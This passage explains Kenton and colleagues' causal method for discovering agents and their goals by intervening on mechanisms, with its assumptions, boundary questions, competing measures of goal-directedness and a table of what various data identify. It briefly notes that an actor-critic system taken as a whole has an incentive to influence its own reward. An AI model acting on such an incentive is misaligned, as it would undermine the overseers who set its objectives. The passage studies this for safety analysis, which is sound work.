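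Next, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. The arrow from the cheese mechanism passes this test automatically, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location too. The arrow from the cheese mechanism is therefore terminal, which makes the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its utility.

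The experimenter would keep each change to a mechanism in place over many trials to give the mouse time to learn. A change to an ordinary variable affects only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, linked by the decisions' effects on the utilities, and no two agents' groups are connected.
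- Agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms.
- Agents choose consistently between equally good rules, so they never switch without a reason.
- Only decisions adapt because of their consequences.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Under these assumptions, the arrows into a decision's mechanism come from exactly the variables that Koller and Milch's s-reachability test picks out when extended to chance and utility variables. One can therefore find a relevance graph by experiment without first drawing the MAID.

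Real systems will often violate the method's assumptions. An agent that fails to notice a change, or learns too slowly, will look like a mechanism. If a human and a robot share a single utility variable, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. It also misses an agent whose action affects its own payoff only because another agent adapts to the first agent's decision rule.

### What counts as the agent

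The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They also usually count a reinforcement learning system's training process as part of the agent, because the finished policy no longer adapts. A system that can read about a change and respond to it, such as a language model, may adapt without further training.

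The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as its utility.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If one models only the critic as an agent, the incentive tests find no incentive to influence the reward, since the critic's only objective is to make accurate predictions. Their method identifies both parts as agents. Treating the whole system as a single agent is also accurate and reveals the incentive to influence the reward.

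The mechanisms can also reveal a problem that an ordinary causal game does not show. Everitt and colleagues, for example, propose rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. If that model learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change its predictions and therefore the system's policy. The game graph is the same whether or not the model learned this way, but the graph with mechanisms has an extra arrow if it did. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive tests are reliable only if no mechanisms other than decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

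*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One could treat the cheese's usual location and the mouse's habits as ordinary variables, with an arrow from one to the other. Their method would then find no agent, although the causal relationships are the same. Repeated trials reduce this problem because they allow one to distinguish lasting changes from one-off ones. In other cases, the choice of which variables to treat as mechanisms can be arbitrary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this choice by defining its measure for ordinary causal Bayesian networks.

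Laurent Orseau and colleagues instead measure how much an assumed goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour. Someone who always takes the fastest route to work is easier to describe by that goal than by a list of turns. Kenton and colleagues reply that this doesn't work for a single yes-or-no choice, whose description is already as short as it can be. Orseau's method could also count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on what a system does and not on what it would do if circumstances changed.

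### What each kind of data can identify

The table below shows what one can learn about each representation from different kinds of data. The entries for action-graph games and networks of influence diagrams (NIDs) follow from how those formats work, not from experiments. The last column assumes that the agents know about the interventions and respond optimally.

| | Actions only | Actions and payoffs | Interventions |
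|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical game | The pure equilibria, but not the edges or payoffs | The edges and payoff tables, with enough combinations of actions | Whose action changes whose best response |
| Action-graph game | The pure equilibria, but not the arrows or payoffs | The payoff functions, with less data if players share nodes | Which counts change a player's best response |
| MAID or causal game | Decision rules, but only for situations that arise | The payoff tables, which help to separate beliefs from preferences | Which variables are decisions and utilities, and which belong together |
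| NID | The probabilities of the candidate models, if they predict different actions | Whether candidate models with different payoffs are correct | Which candidate model an agent uses, if the models predict different responses |
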